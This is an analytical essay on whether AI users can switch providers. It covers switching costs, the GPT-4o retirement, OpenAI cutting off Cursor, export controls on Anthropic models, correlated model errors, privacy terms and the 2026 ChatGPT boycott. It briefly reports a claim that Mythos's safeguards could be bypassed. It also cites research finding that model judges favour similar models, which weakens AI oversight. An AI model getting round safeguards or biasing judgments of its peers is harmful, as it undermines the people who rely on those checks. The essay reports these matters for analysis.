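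The main problem for a business that switches providers is the setup work it may have to redo, which Taboga lists. Programming agents need permission to change a company's code, and engineers connect them to the systems that test and release it. Other connections let a model reach the company's databases, each with its own passwords and access rules. Companies also write prompts, and tests of the model's answers, to suit the way one model behaves. Someone who only asks a chatbot questions has none of this to redo. This difference between customers helps to explain why *Beyond Benchmarks*, which describes a different group of customers from Taboga, calls switching costs negligible while Taboga considers them an important protection for the incumbents.

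Contracts also make switching harder, because each new provider requires another security review and another agreement about how it will handle data. Taboga notes that banks, hospitals and public bodies need a supplier they can hold liable if something goes wrong. The bank JPMorgan built its own AI portal, which serves more than 200,000 employees, so that it could move between outside models. Another bank, Morgan Stanley, deliberately relied on OpenAI alone.

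An employer's freedom to switch providers doesn't extend to its employees. Someone at Morgan Stanley who preferred Claude for work would have had to persuade the bank or use it without permission. Many employees elsewhere seem to use AI tools without permission. Costa cites the research firm Gartner, which reports that 69% of organisations suspect or have evidence that staff use prohibited public AI tools, and describes one case in which $120,000 of yearly spending on AI was found on employees' cards. These employees have a way to switch, but they could be disciplined for it. Colleagues who obey the rules have not necessarily consented to the approved provider.

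### Attachment and the GPT-4o protests

Some people stay with a provider because they are attached to a particular model, and exporting their data doesn't help with that. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested, some saying it felt like losing a friend, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Users protested again, but OpenAI went ahead.

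This is the loyalty that Hirschman described, although these people were loyal to the product more than to the company. No rival could offer GPT-4o and nobody could run it at home, because OpenAI had never published the model's weights.

The two outcomes fit his view that managers listen to complaints when they believe the people complaining might leave. In August 2025 OpenAI had just changed the product for everyone at once and couldn't know how many would cancel. It restored GPT-4o only for paying subscribers, the users who could cancel. By January it could see how few people still used the model. Even 0.1% of ChatGPT's users was probably several hundred thousand people, but losing them all would hardly have affected OpenAI's revenue. Other explanations are possible, including the cost of running an old model and concern about users who had become emotionally dependent on it.

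The protests also show that user numbers don't necessarily indicate consent. Many of the people who publicly demanded GPT-4o's return were still using ChatGPT while they campaigned, so OpenAI's weekly totals counted them the same way as satisfied customers.

### When the provider leaves

In 2026, OpenAI and the US government each showed that someone other than the customer can decide when the customer leaves, a possibility that discussions of exit usually overlook.

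Cursor is a programming tool that lets developers choose among several companies' models. SpaceX, which by then owned xAI, agreed in June 2026 to buy Cursor for $60 billion. On 28 August, after the purchase had gone through, OpenAI told SpaceX that it would stop supplying Cursor and proposed to cut it off on 12 November. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* explains that the contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership. OpenAI said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms, because Twitter, after Elon Musk bought it, had broken a contract with OpenAI, and because Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. Cursor would not get OpenAI's next model, Astra, at all.

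OpenAI acknowledged that its decision to stop supplying models to Cursor would most affect developers, who had no part in the quarrel. They did have alternatives, since Cursor already offered xAI's Grok 4.5 on every plan, as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*. The investor Tunguz, citing Cursor's reply, writes that OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of Cursor's traffic. Developers who wanted to keep using those models could connect Cursor to their own OpenAI accounts, but *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off* (Popular AI, 2026) warned that several of the tool's most convenient features wouldn't work that way because they depend on access through Cursor. Developers also had eleven weeks to prepare, the longest notice the contract allowed. European law would not have given them more time because, as Constantin points out, its switching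 rules protect customers only when they choose to leave a provider.

Users of Claude Fable 5 lost access without notice. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026, together with a more restricted one called Mythos 5. Three days later the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to the company to put both under export controls. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), another company had claimed it could get round Mythos's safeguards, and officials had failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says the order arrived at 5:21 that afternoon and barred access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Fortune (2026) confirms that this included Anthropic employees who weren't citizens. The company said it could comply only by switching both models off for everybody, including Americans,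 and did so that night. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day, according to a notice written for Claude that Willison (2026) quotes on a blog. Mythos 5 returned more slowly. Anthropic first restored it to a set of American organisations that the government had approved, and kept negotiating about the rest.

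Competition made the suspension easier to bear. Anthropic's older models stayed available throughout, and anyone who needed something stronger could try OpenAI or Google. A user with three chatbots, like the typical respondent to the survey, may have lost very little. But being able to switch gave users no say in the order. If republicans asked who could have contested it, most people outside the United States could name nobody they can vote for. A hospital in Lyon that had used Fable 5 could have moved to Gemini that weekend, but the Commerce Department could have sent Google the same letter. Tunguz reports that OpenAI, too, launched its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of trusted partners first, at the government's request. To avoid US government control altogether, the hospital would have needed a provider in another country, subject to that country's government, or an open-weight model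 on its own machines.

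## How much the rival providers differ

Someone who can easily switch to a rival provider gains little if the rival has the same fault, as in Hirschman's three-firm example. Staying with the first provider is then poor evidence of consent. It therefore matters how much frontier developers differ in what their models do, what terms they set, and whose money and computing hardware they depend on.

### Why good models agree anyway

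Two models can agree on most questions even if their mistakes are unrelated. Suppose each answers 90 of 100 exam questions correctly. The second model will be right on about nine tenths of the 90 questions the first got right, or 81, and wrong on about a tenth of the 10 the first got wrong, or one. They will therefore both be right or both be wrong on about 82 questions. Two models with unrelated mistakes that each score 50 would match on only about 50 questions, 25 right and 25 wrong. The better pair agree more often because most questions have one right answer, and good models usually find it.

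In general, if the two accuracies are *a* and *b*, the agreement to expect by chance is *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). Researchers can then work out how much of the remaining room for agreement a pair of models fills:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If the two 90% models matched on 91 questions instead of 82, their similarity would be 0.09 / 0.18, or 0.5. Unrelated models would score 0 and identical ones 1. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) refined this measure in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They counted two different wrong answers as a disagreement and used the probability each model gave to every option, not just the option it picked.

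It is useful for a dissatisfied customer to know whether a rival provider makes the same mistakes. Rivals do not need to disagree about settled facts, such as the boiling point of water.

### Shared mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On Stanford University's Helm leaderboard, each question had three wrong options, so two models guessing among them would agree a third of the time. Pairs of the 71 models on Helm agreed 60% of the time on average. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, pairs of the 349 models agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for guessing.

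The same study also compared models from the same company with similar models from different companies, which bears more directly on switching. Two models from the same company shared their wrong answers only about two percentage points more often on Helm, and about seven points more often on Hugging Face. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, regardless of who built them. Goel and colleagues found the same trend when they sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with other developers' models in its group.

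Many of those models are now old, but tests of newer ones give similar results. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 15 models from nine providers on exam questions. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) studies models that judge which of two answers is better, and compares frontier judges from different providers with Gemini judges. The table shows how strongly the models' errors were correlated, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match.

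| Task | Same provider | Different providers |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed exam questions (Chen) | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Harder exam questions (Chen) | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Judging answers (*Agreement Overstates Evidence*) | 0.40 (Gemini only) | 0.42 |

Forecasts seem to be even more alike. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors that GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made on 568 forecasting questions. The usual range among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.

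This weakens one of the better reasons for using several chatbots, which is to check one against another. The diary participant who pasted Claude's answers into ChatGPT for assessment was relying on ChatGPT to notice what Claude had missed. Goel and colleagues found that models acting as judges favour models that resemble them. One of Alibaba's Qwen models judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a Llama model from Meta 67% of the time, even though Llama had done better on a multiple-choice version of the test, scoring 51% to the smaller Qwen's 41%. The bias wasn't limited to models from the same family, and it remained after the researchers accounted for accuracy.

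Taking a vote doesn't solve the problem either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, so different models got different questions right, but a user had no way to tell which answer to trust. Chen tried four automatic methods of sending each question to whichever model would answer it best, and the most successful captured only 9% of the possible gain.

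### Hard questions or similar models

All of these results depend on what unrelated models would have done. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that the usual answer is too simple because questions vary in difficulty. "Monoculture" is the common name for many decisions coming from the same model or from models that behave alike. Nikhil Garg also worked on the study of correlated errors.

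Suppose, for example, that 80 of the 100 exam questions are so easy that both models always get them right. On the other 20, each model independently has an even chance of being right. Each still scores 90, but now both are right on 85 questions and both are wrong on five, so they match on 90 questions, not 82. The formula would give them a similarity of 0.44, although the extra matches arise only because some questions are harder than others.

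When Jo and colleagues adjusted for question difficulty on the same two leaderboards, the excess agreement shrank a great deal, and for some pairs it became slightly negative. This seems to seriously weaken the case for monoculture, but the researchers had to estimate difficulty from the models' own results, because nobody knows in advance how hard a question is for an AI model. When they used only OpenAI's models, the similarity nearly vanished, because any question that all of those models got wrong looked hard. The similarity returned as they added other companies' models. The models on Helm may therefore be fairly independent, or they may be so alike that the method can't detect it.

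The dispute matters less to someone deciding whether to switch than it does to researchers. If ChatGPT gives the wrong answer to a tax question and Gemini would too, moving to Gemini won't help, whatever the explanation. But the explanation affects what competition could achieve later. If the models share a mistake because their developers trained them on similar material, a rival could win customers by training differently. If the question is simply too hard for current models, the mistake is more like the faults Hirschman described that nobody knows how to fix, and no rival can yet offer a better answer.

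### Lasting strengths and changing characters

Models can differ in overall quality as well as in their exam mistakes. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, studied 422 models from 59 organisations on LM Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the top model and the tenth shrank by 53%, and the gap between the top model and the fiftieth shrank by 66%. A customer who leaves the leading provider therefore gives up much less quality than before, so switching is a more reasonable alternative.

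The developers still had different strengths, however. The researchers removed each developer's overall strength from the scores to see what it was relatively good or bad at. Google's and Meta's models were relatively strong in creative writing and long conversations, and relatively weak in coding and mathematics. OpenAI and Anthropic were in a different cluster. Of 104 combinations of developer and category, 29 stayed above or below average in every quarter. Most of the rest fluctuated, and the differences had shrunk again by the end of the period. Even so, the choice of developer has probably mattered throughout for someone who writes fiction.

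The same data suggest that competition can correct some faults. When a developer released a new model, it tended to improve most where it had been furthest behind. Where it had been ten points further behind, it tended to improve by about five points more. Raman and colleagues do not claim that the leaderboard caused this. If competition did contribute, it worked on qualities that users can compare and vote on. Visitors to LM Arena see two answers side by side but not how much electricity was used to train either model, so their votes give developers no reason to use less.

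Models differ more when they interact with others. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models from seven developers play 38 games from economics. One was the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. They get three points each if both cooperate and one each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets five points and the other player gets none. The models were similar in coordination games, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. People playing a single round cooperate about 37% of the time.

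Comparing those two models exaggerates how far the companies differ, because GPT-5 Nano is small and cheap and Opus is large. OpenAI's larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48% of the time, and Anthropic's small Haiku models about 40%. Still, Affonso found that the provider predicted cooperation better than a model's size or generation did. In the last round of a ten-round game, when the other player can no longer retaliate, Gemini 3 Pro never cooperated, while Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time. That difference might matter a great deal to a business that lets a model negotiate with its regular suppliers.

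A customer would have trouble choosing a provider by how cooperative its models are, because that can change between releases. Cooperation among OpenAI's small models fell from 50% to 1.5% over successive releases, while Google's rose from 8% to 57%. A customer who picked OpenAI over Google for this reason could have ended up with the less cooperative models just by accepting upgrades. Neither company advertises a cooperation rate, so few customers would have noticed.

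### Taste, and what users control themselves

Models from different providers can give very similar answers to open-ended requests. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models from more than 20 developers to name one example from each of 96 categories. Asked for a tree, they said "oak" 95% of the time. In 28 categories, at least 80% of the replies were the same. Told to pick any word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. In 18 of the 20 categories with comparable human data, the models' answers were more concentrated than people's.

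Longer answers are harder to compare. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 26,000 open-ended requests from real users and concluded that different models give very similar replies. In its best-known example, it reported that a request for a metaphor about time produced just two main groups of answers, rivers and weavers. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) repeated that request with 15 newer models and found one dominant answer and many rare ones. About 80% of replies compared time to a river, and others compared it to a pickpocket, a glacier or a calligrapher.

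Schaeffer and colleagues objected mainly to the baseline. The original study had compared replies to the same request with replies to different requests, which will naturally be less alike. They instead took pairs of replies that answered the same request with different ideas, and found that 20% to 32% of these pairs counted as near-identical by the original standard. Some extra similarity remained after this correction, but how much similarity would be worrying depends on how varied people's replies would be, and neither team collected replies from people.

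They also found that changing the prompt made the replies more varied. A user who wants more variety may therefore do better to ask the same model for something unusual than to ask a rival the same question. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) offers some evidence that users keep this sort of control. The study covered 61,565 entries to programming contests on the website Kaggle. Programmers often have to supply an arbitrary starting number, called a seed. By May 2026, about 92% of entries that set one used 42, a joke from Douglas Adams's novel, and AI tools seem to have spread this choice. Variable names and routine steps also became more alike. The contestants' methods for solving the problems did not, perhaps because contestants told the AI which method to use and left the details to it. Kaggle contestants have a strong incentive to stand out, so people who want an email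 written quickly may keep less control.

### When somebody else picks the model

A job applicant can't choose which model screens the application. If employers' models make the same mistakes, the applicant could be rejected everywhere for the same bad reason, even if every employer compared providers before choosing one. Kim and colleagues simulated this with real CVs and job descriptions, with each firm interviewing the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% would have got no interviews (0.75 to the power of 20). When each firm used a model drawn at random from those in the study, about 20% got none.

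Random ranking is a strange standard, because good recruiters would also agree about some weak applicants. *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, which tested 50 models on six prediction tasks in 2025, found that the models are similar but that few people are rejected by all of them. Even rewording the instructions to one model changed some of its decisions.

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) doubt that shared models would do applicants much harm. If there are 100 candidates for 90 jobs, ten will go without whether the firms use one algorithm or 90, because a firm whose first choice has taken another job will hire the next person on its list. They add that bias may be easier to find in one algorithm than in many. They accept that using a variety of algorithms brings in more information, as long as each is about as good as the single one it replaces, and leads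 firms to try out more unusual candidates.

Their argument shows that similar models needn't put more people out of work, but it doesn't give the ten a way to object. If all the firms' models mark people down for career breaks, for instance, those people are harmed, and cancelling their own chatbot subscriptions won't change that. The firms could switch providers, but they may not know there is a problem, and a rival model might mark down the same people.

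### Terms for users' conversations

The providers are most clearly alike in how they use people's chats. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, examined the privacy policies of six American developers. All six appeared to train their models on users' conversations unless the user objected, and some kept the conversations indefinitely. The material could include health information and uploaded files. Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, likewise found that every major provider trained on consumer chats by default.

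Someone who objects to that default won't find a major rival with a better one, but may not need to leave. Most of the services let users opt out, so they can refuse the term and keep the product, which switching could never achieve. This is where the providers begin to differ, because some make refusing harder than others:

- According to Tom's Guide's *I checked the privacy settings of every major AI chatbot*, Meta gives users in the United States no simple switch for turning training off.
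- Christakis found that with at least two providers, clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down overrides the opt-out for the whole conversation. Another makes users choose between keeping continuity across their chats and limiting how it reuses their data.
- One provider deletes chats after 30 days if the user refuses training but keeps them for up to five years if the user agrees.
- Only some companies say they remove identifying details before training, and some let employees or contractors read chats, according to a summary of the privacy research by Stanford (2025).

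A careful user can act on these differences. A Meta AI user who wants a simple way to refuse can get one from a rival, so staying despite knowing this is some evidence that they accept Meta's terms. But few people would learn that a thumbs-up cancels their earlier refusal unless they read the policy closely. Simmons's conditions for tacit consent require people to know how to object, and a setting that a stray click can reverse hardly meets them.

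Customers with more bargaining power get better terms. Tom's Guide notes that Microsoft doesn't train its foundation models on chats from work accounts, while people with personal accounts have to opt out in their settings. Providers' terms may also be converging. In July 2026 Google said it would train by default on photos and other material uploaded through Search, and Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI* (2026) reports that Meta, Google and OpenAI are all exploring advertising in their chatbots. A user who left one of them to avoid advertisements might have to move again.

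### Safety promises, investors and suppliers

Some users want to pay whichever company is most careful. The companies make different promises, and Anthropic and OpenAI have taken different positions on military contracts. But the companies' promises on the gravest risks have a common origin. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and ten other companies promised to publish safety frameworks. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its severe risks below thresholds that each company sets for itself in advance.

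Some of the frameworks made an exception for competition. OpenAI's April 2025 version allowed the company to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and Anthropic's October 2024 policy contained a similar provision. This is understandable because one company's restraint achieves less once a rival has created the danger. But a customer who chose either company for its caution was also relying partly on its competitors' caution.

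The rivals also finance and supply one another. Legal filings made public in March 2025 showed that Google owned 14% of Anthropic, without voting rights. That October, Anthropic said it would use up to a million of Google's specialised AI chips. A customer who moved from Gemini to Claude to get away from Google would therefore still have contributed to Google's income, though less directly.

Microsoft announced in October 2025 that it held about 27% of OpenAI, a stake it valued at roughly $135 billion. The following month it agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, which committed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft. As part of the same deal, the chipmaker Nvidia, which had already announced plans to invest in OpenAI, agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. Also in November, OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract for computing capacity with Amazon, one of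 Anthropic's largest investors.

An investor with money in two rivals loses less when a customer moves between them, so it has less reason to press either to improve. This effect is probably small for Microsoft, because its stake in OpenAI was much larger than its stake in the other. Its position as a supplier may matter more, since it sells computing to both and earns money whichever one is growing. Nvidia also gains from both. Google's chips give developers an alternative, but the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures chips for both Nvidia and Google, so an earthquake or a blockade in Taiwan could hold up most of the frontier developers at once.

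The companies still compete hard for customers, and a novelist who dislikes one model's prose or a patient who wants a dependable way to keep health questions out of training can find a provider that suits them better. But for someone who objects to the race to build more powerful models, every frontier developer they could switch to is also taking part, often with money or equipment from the company they left.

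## The 2026 boycott of ChatGPT

On 27 February 2026 Anthropic lost its contract with the US military because it refused the Pentagon's terms. OpenAI announced its own contract within hours, and many ChatGPT users responded by moving to Claude. The two companies seemed to differ on the issue these users cared about, so if switching gives people any power over AI companies, it should have given them some here.

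### The dispute over surveillance and weapons

Anthropic had supplied the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, since June 2024. Its contracts excluded the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human. In January 2026 the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, complained about AI models that "won't allow you to fight wars". *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth jabs Anthropic over safety policies* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that he meant Anthropic's. Hegseth then told officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts, and on 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept the phrase. These dates come from *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which takes them from a court's opinion.

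Amodei refused on 26 February. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) supports using AI for foreign intelligence and accepts that fully autonomous weapons may one day be critical to national defence, but argues that today's models aren't reliable enough to run them. Amodei also objected to surveillance that the law permits. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. According to Amodei, the Pentagon had threatened to declare Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label for companies tied to foreign adversaries, and to compel it to cooperate under the Defense Production Act. He pointed out that the first threat treated Claude as a danger and the second treated it as indispensable.

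Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the military had no interest in either use, DW reported. If so, the two sides were mainly arguing about who sets the limits. The Pentagon had a reasonable case, since Americans can vote out a government but not Amodei. Amodei answered that the law had not caught up with what AI can do, so a promise to obey it did not cover the surveillance that worried him most.

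On 27 February President Trump announced that federal agencies would stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the supply chain designation. The designation applied only to work on Pentagon contracts, so Anthropic assured other customers that they would keep their access (*Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*, 2026). Anthropic sued, and in August a federal judge in California called the designation "illegal and baseless" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). In September, however, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority said the Pentagon reasonably feared that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it doing military work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). By mid-October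 Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*).

### What OpenAI agreed to

Many people assumed that OpenAI had accepted what Anthropic refused, but OpenAI denied this. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists the same two prohibitions as Anthropic's and adds a third, on high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. OpenAI would run its models in the cloud rather than on devices such as drones, keep its own safety filters, and have staff with security clearances follow the work. It argued that these measures made its limits easier to enforce than Anthropic's.

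But the contract also let the Pentagon use the models for "all lawful purposes", and its limits relied heavily on existing law. After a weekend of criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon agreed on additional wording, which OpenAI published on 2 March. The table compares the positions.

| | Anthropic's position | OpenAI's wording, 28 February | OpenAI's wording, 2 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass domestic surveillance, even where it is legal | No "unconstrained monitoring" of private information, as existing law defines the limits | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with personal data bought from companies |
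| Autonomous weapons | None that are fully autonomous, for now | No independent control of weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires a human | No change announced |
| Intelligence agencies such as the NSA | Lawful foreign intelligence is acceptable | No specific exclusion | They would need a new agreement |

The second version covers the purchased data that Amodei had warned about, which moved OpenAI noticeably closer to Anthropic on surveillance. It still has gaps. It forbids "intentional" and "deliberate" surveillance, and lawyers could disagree about whether that covers Americans whose data the military collects while looking for someone else. On weapons, a policy that doesn't require human control imposes no limit. In response to the worry that the government might loosen its rules, OpenAI said the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood when it was signed.

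### How many people left

The campaign to quit ChatGPT started before the Pentagon deal. TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* traces it to the news that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a political fund that supports Trump. At that stage the organisers, who call themselves QuitGPT, claimed about 17,000 pledges. After the deal, their count rose to 1.5 million by 2 March, according to Farrant's *'Cancel ChatGPT'* (2026), and soon afterwards to 2.5 million.

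The campaign's figure of 2.5 million includes anyone who cancelled a subscription, pledged to stop using the app or shared news of the boycott on social media, according to FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal*. Other accounts often treat it as a count of people who left. The Business Standard's *Over 2.5m users boycott ChatGPT after OpenAI-Pentagon deal* says that 2.5 million people "already left", although it also describes what the figure is based on. By June the campaign claimed four million on the same basis, and *Raving Against the Machine*, an article about its organisers, reports this as four million cancelled subscriptions. Even if all 2.5 million had left in March, they would have been about one in 360 of ChatGPT's more than 900 million weekly users.

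App data are better evidence because they don't depend on people volunteering. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, reports figures from the measurement firm Sensor Tower. On Saturday 28 February, American uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295% from the day before, to about four times Friday's level. The usual daily change was 9%. Over the four days to 3 March, uninstalls averaged about three times their earlier level.

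The percentage doesn't show how many people uninstalled the app, however, and someone who deletes it can keep their subscription and use the website. Most newcomers also seem to have downloaded the app anyway. eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract* cites Sensor Tower figures showing that downloads fell 13% on Saturday and another 5% on Sunday, to about 83% of Friday's level.

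Claude reached first place in Apple's American App Store the same Saturday (Axios, *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga*, 2026). The ranking reflects recent downloads rather than total users, and ChatGPT was still second. On Google's store that Monday, ChatGPT was second and Claude fifth (Fortune, 2026). Claude's daily sign-ups had quadrupled since the start of the year, according to the same Fortune report, but some of that growth must have come before the dispute.

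### A boycott with somewhere to go

Hirschman called the boycott a true hybrid of exit and voice, since customers leave but promise to return if the company changes. He had in mind customers who had no other supplier but could do without the product for a while. Such a boycott resembles a strike because it hurts both sides, and the customers' sacrifice shows the company how much they care.

QuitGPT fits only part of this description. Unlike with an ordinary departure, OpenAI could read the reason for this one in the press and in its app reviews. eWeek reports that one-star reviews rose 775% that Saturday and doubled again on Sunday.

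The boycott mostly lacked sacrifice, though. People posted guides to moving from ChatGPT to Claude, and anyone who already used several chatbots gave up very little by switching. That made joining easier, but also weaker evidence of strong feeling. Some of the campaign's own material also lacked the promise to return. In a February copy of its website, QuitGPT wrote that OpenAI was losing three times what it earned and that a boycott could "push OpenAI over the edge". QuitGPT wanted to make an example of the company so that other chief executives would hesitate to work with Trump. If OpenAI's managers believed that these customers would never come back, they had less reason to make concessions to them.

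The campaign also listed smaller private and open-source services, so boycotters did not have to switch to another frontier developer, though the rankings suggest that many went to Claude. In September the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called for a boycott of all generative AI in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (2026), on the grounds that the leading companies were doing something dangerous without public consent. Moving from ChatGPT to Claude would not count as joining Marcus's boycott.

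### Whether the boycott changed the contract

The boycott is a plausible cause of the change to the contract, which came three days after the deal and addressed one of the critics' main complaints. Axios reported on 3 March that OpenAI and the Pentagon had agreed to the change after a widespread backlash but had not yet signed the new language.

OpenAI's own employees were also publicly questioning the deal, and The Decoder credits both them and the users who cancelled for the new clauses. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the clauses in a message he had originally written for staff, which suggests that he was at least as worried about them as about subscribers. An AI company can replace a subscriber more easily than an experienced researcher, who could leave for a rival. Noam Brown, who works at OpenAI, gave a third explanation. In remarks quoted by TechRadar, he said the original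 language had left "legitimate questions unanswered" about new ways in which AI might enable legal surveillance. Altman also admitted that the company shouldn't have rushed the announcement, so OpenAI might have corrected the language even without a boycott.

The pressures on OpenAI all arrived together that weekend, so it's impossible to separate their effects or know what the company would have done without the boycott. The campaign's earlier phase offers a rough comparison. OpenAI made no public response when QuitGPT had 17,000 pledges and was complaining about donations, but it acted within days when uninstalls surged and staff also objected. That fits the idea that the size of a boycott matters, although the second complaint was also easier to satisfy, because OpenAI could add a clause to a contract but couldn't take back its president's donation.

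This case shows that a frontier developer can reopen an agreement with its own government within days when users and staff object, so public pressure does sometimes influence these companies. A single case can't show how often this would happen, or whether switching alone would have been enough. The departures probably helped by making the criticism harder to wait out.

The value of the concession is also uncertain. The Intercept (2026) found that OpenAI's shifting explanations that week raised further questions about what it would do for the government. Outsiders can read the clauses OpenAI chose to publish but can't watch the military use the models. Sarah Shoker, a former leader of OpenAI's geopolitics team, told TechRadar that layers of secrecy would severely hinder efforts to understand what military AI does in war. Brown welcomed the new wording but thought the world shouldn't have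 to rely on trusting AI labs or intelligence agencies.

### OpenAI's revenue

The boycott can't have cost OpenAI much. If all 2.5 million people in the campaign's count had been paying $20 a month and cancelled, OpenAI would have lost $600 million a year, or nearly 5% of the $13 billion in revenue it expected for 2025 (Fortune, 2025). But only about one ChatGPT user in 18 had an individual subscription in February 2026. If the boycotters were typical, about 140,000 of them paid, and losing them all would have cost about $33 million a year, or about 0.25% of that revenue. The true figure may be higher, because people angry enough to join a campaign may be likelier than most to subscribe, or lower, because the count may include people who only shared a post.

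Later figures show no lasting fall in ChatGPT's use. In June it was still well ahead of its rivals in Comscore's American sample, and in November it had about a third more weekly users than in February. OpenAI might have grown faster without the boycott, but any difference is too small to see in these totals.

A decline would also have been weak evidence that the boycott had worked. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* points out that ChatGPT was already losing market share, which it attributes to stronger rivals, dissatisfaction with the product and the ease of trying alternatives. Spending on subscriptions in Europe had levelled off months earlier, according to Deutsche Bank's analysts.

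The Algorithmic Bridge also considers whether a boycott could spread from a minority to most users, citing a 2018 experiment by Damon Centola and colleagues in which a committed minority tried to replace a convention their group had settled on. A minority of about a quarter was usually enough. A quarter of ChatGPT's users in March would have been 225 million people. The comparison is loose because people in the experiment gained by matching one another, whereas somebody who asks a chatbot for a recipe loses nothing if their friends use a different one. People can therefore leave ChatGPT without waiting for others, but each departure does little to make others follow.

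### Military use of AI

The United States began its war on Iran the day Claude topped the App Store, and the military was using Claude to help choose targets. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) describes how Palantir's Maven Smart System used Claude and other AI tools to generate targets, rank them and match weapons to them. US forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. A missile also hit an elementary school in Minab that day and killed at least 120 children. Investigations by Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and several news organisations concluded that the missile was probably an American-made Tomahawk.

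Amodei told Bloomberg in June that the strike was "a really terrible thing to happen". He said he didn't know exactly how the military had used the models, but that the use didn't break Anthropic's policies because a human made the final decision. The Next Web objected that if he didn't know how the military used Claude, he couldn't know whether a human had made the final decision. This seems right, unless Amodei meant only that Maven's procedures require a human to approve each target, which is a much weaker assurance when the system produces targets so quickly. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who created the original Project Maven, warned in June that using Claude in Maven could dilute human judgement. It is unknown whether Claude had any part in selecting the school.

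This was consistent with Anthropic's public statements. Amodei's statement of 26 February listed intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among Claude's military uses. On 5 March, in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, he promised to keep supplying the military at nominal cost until the military had a replacement. Users who objected to domestic mass surveillance had a reason to prefer Anthropic that weekend, but those who switched because they objected to AI in warfare had moved from a company that had just signed a contract for classified work to one whose model the military was already using to help plan air strikes. Both companies' terms allowed AI to propose targets as long as a person approved them.

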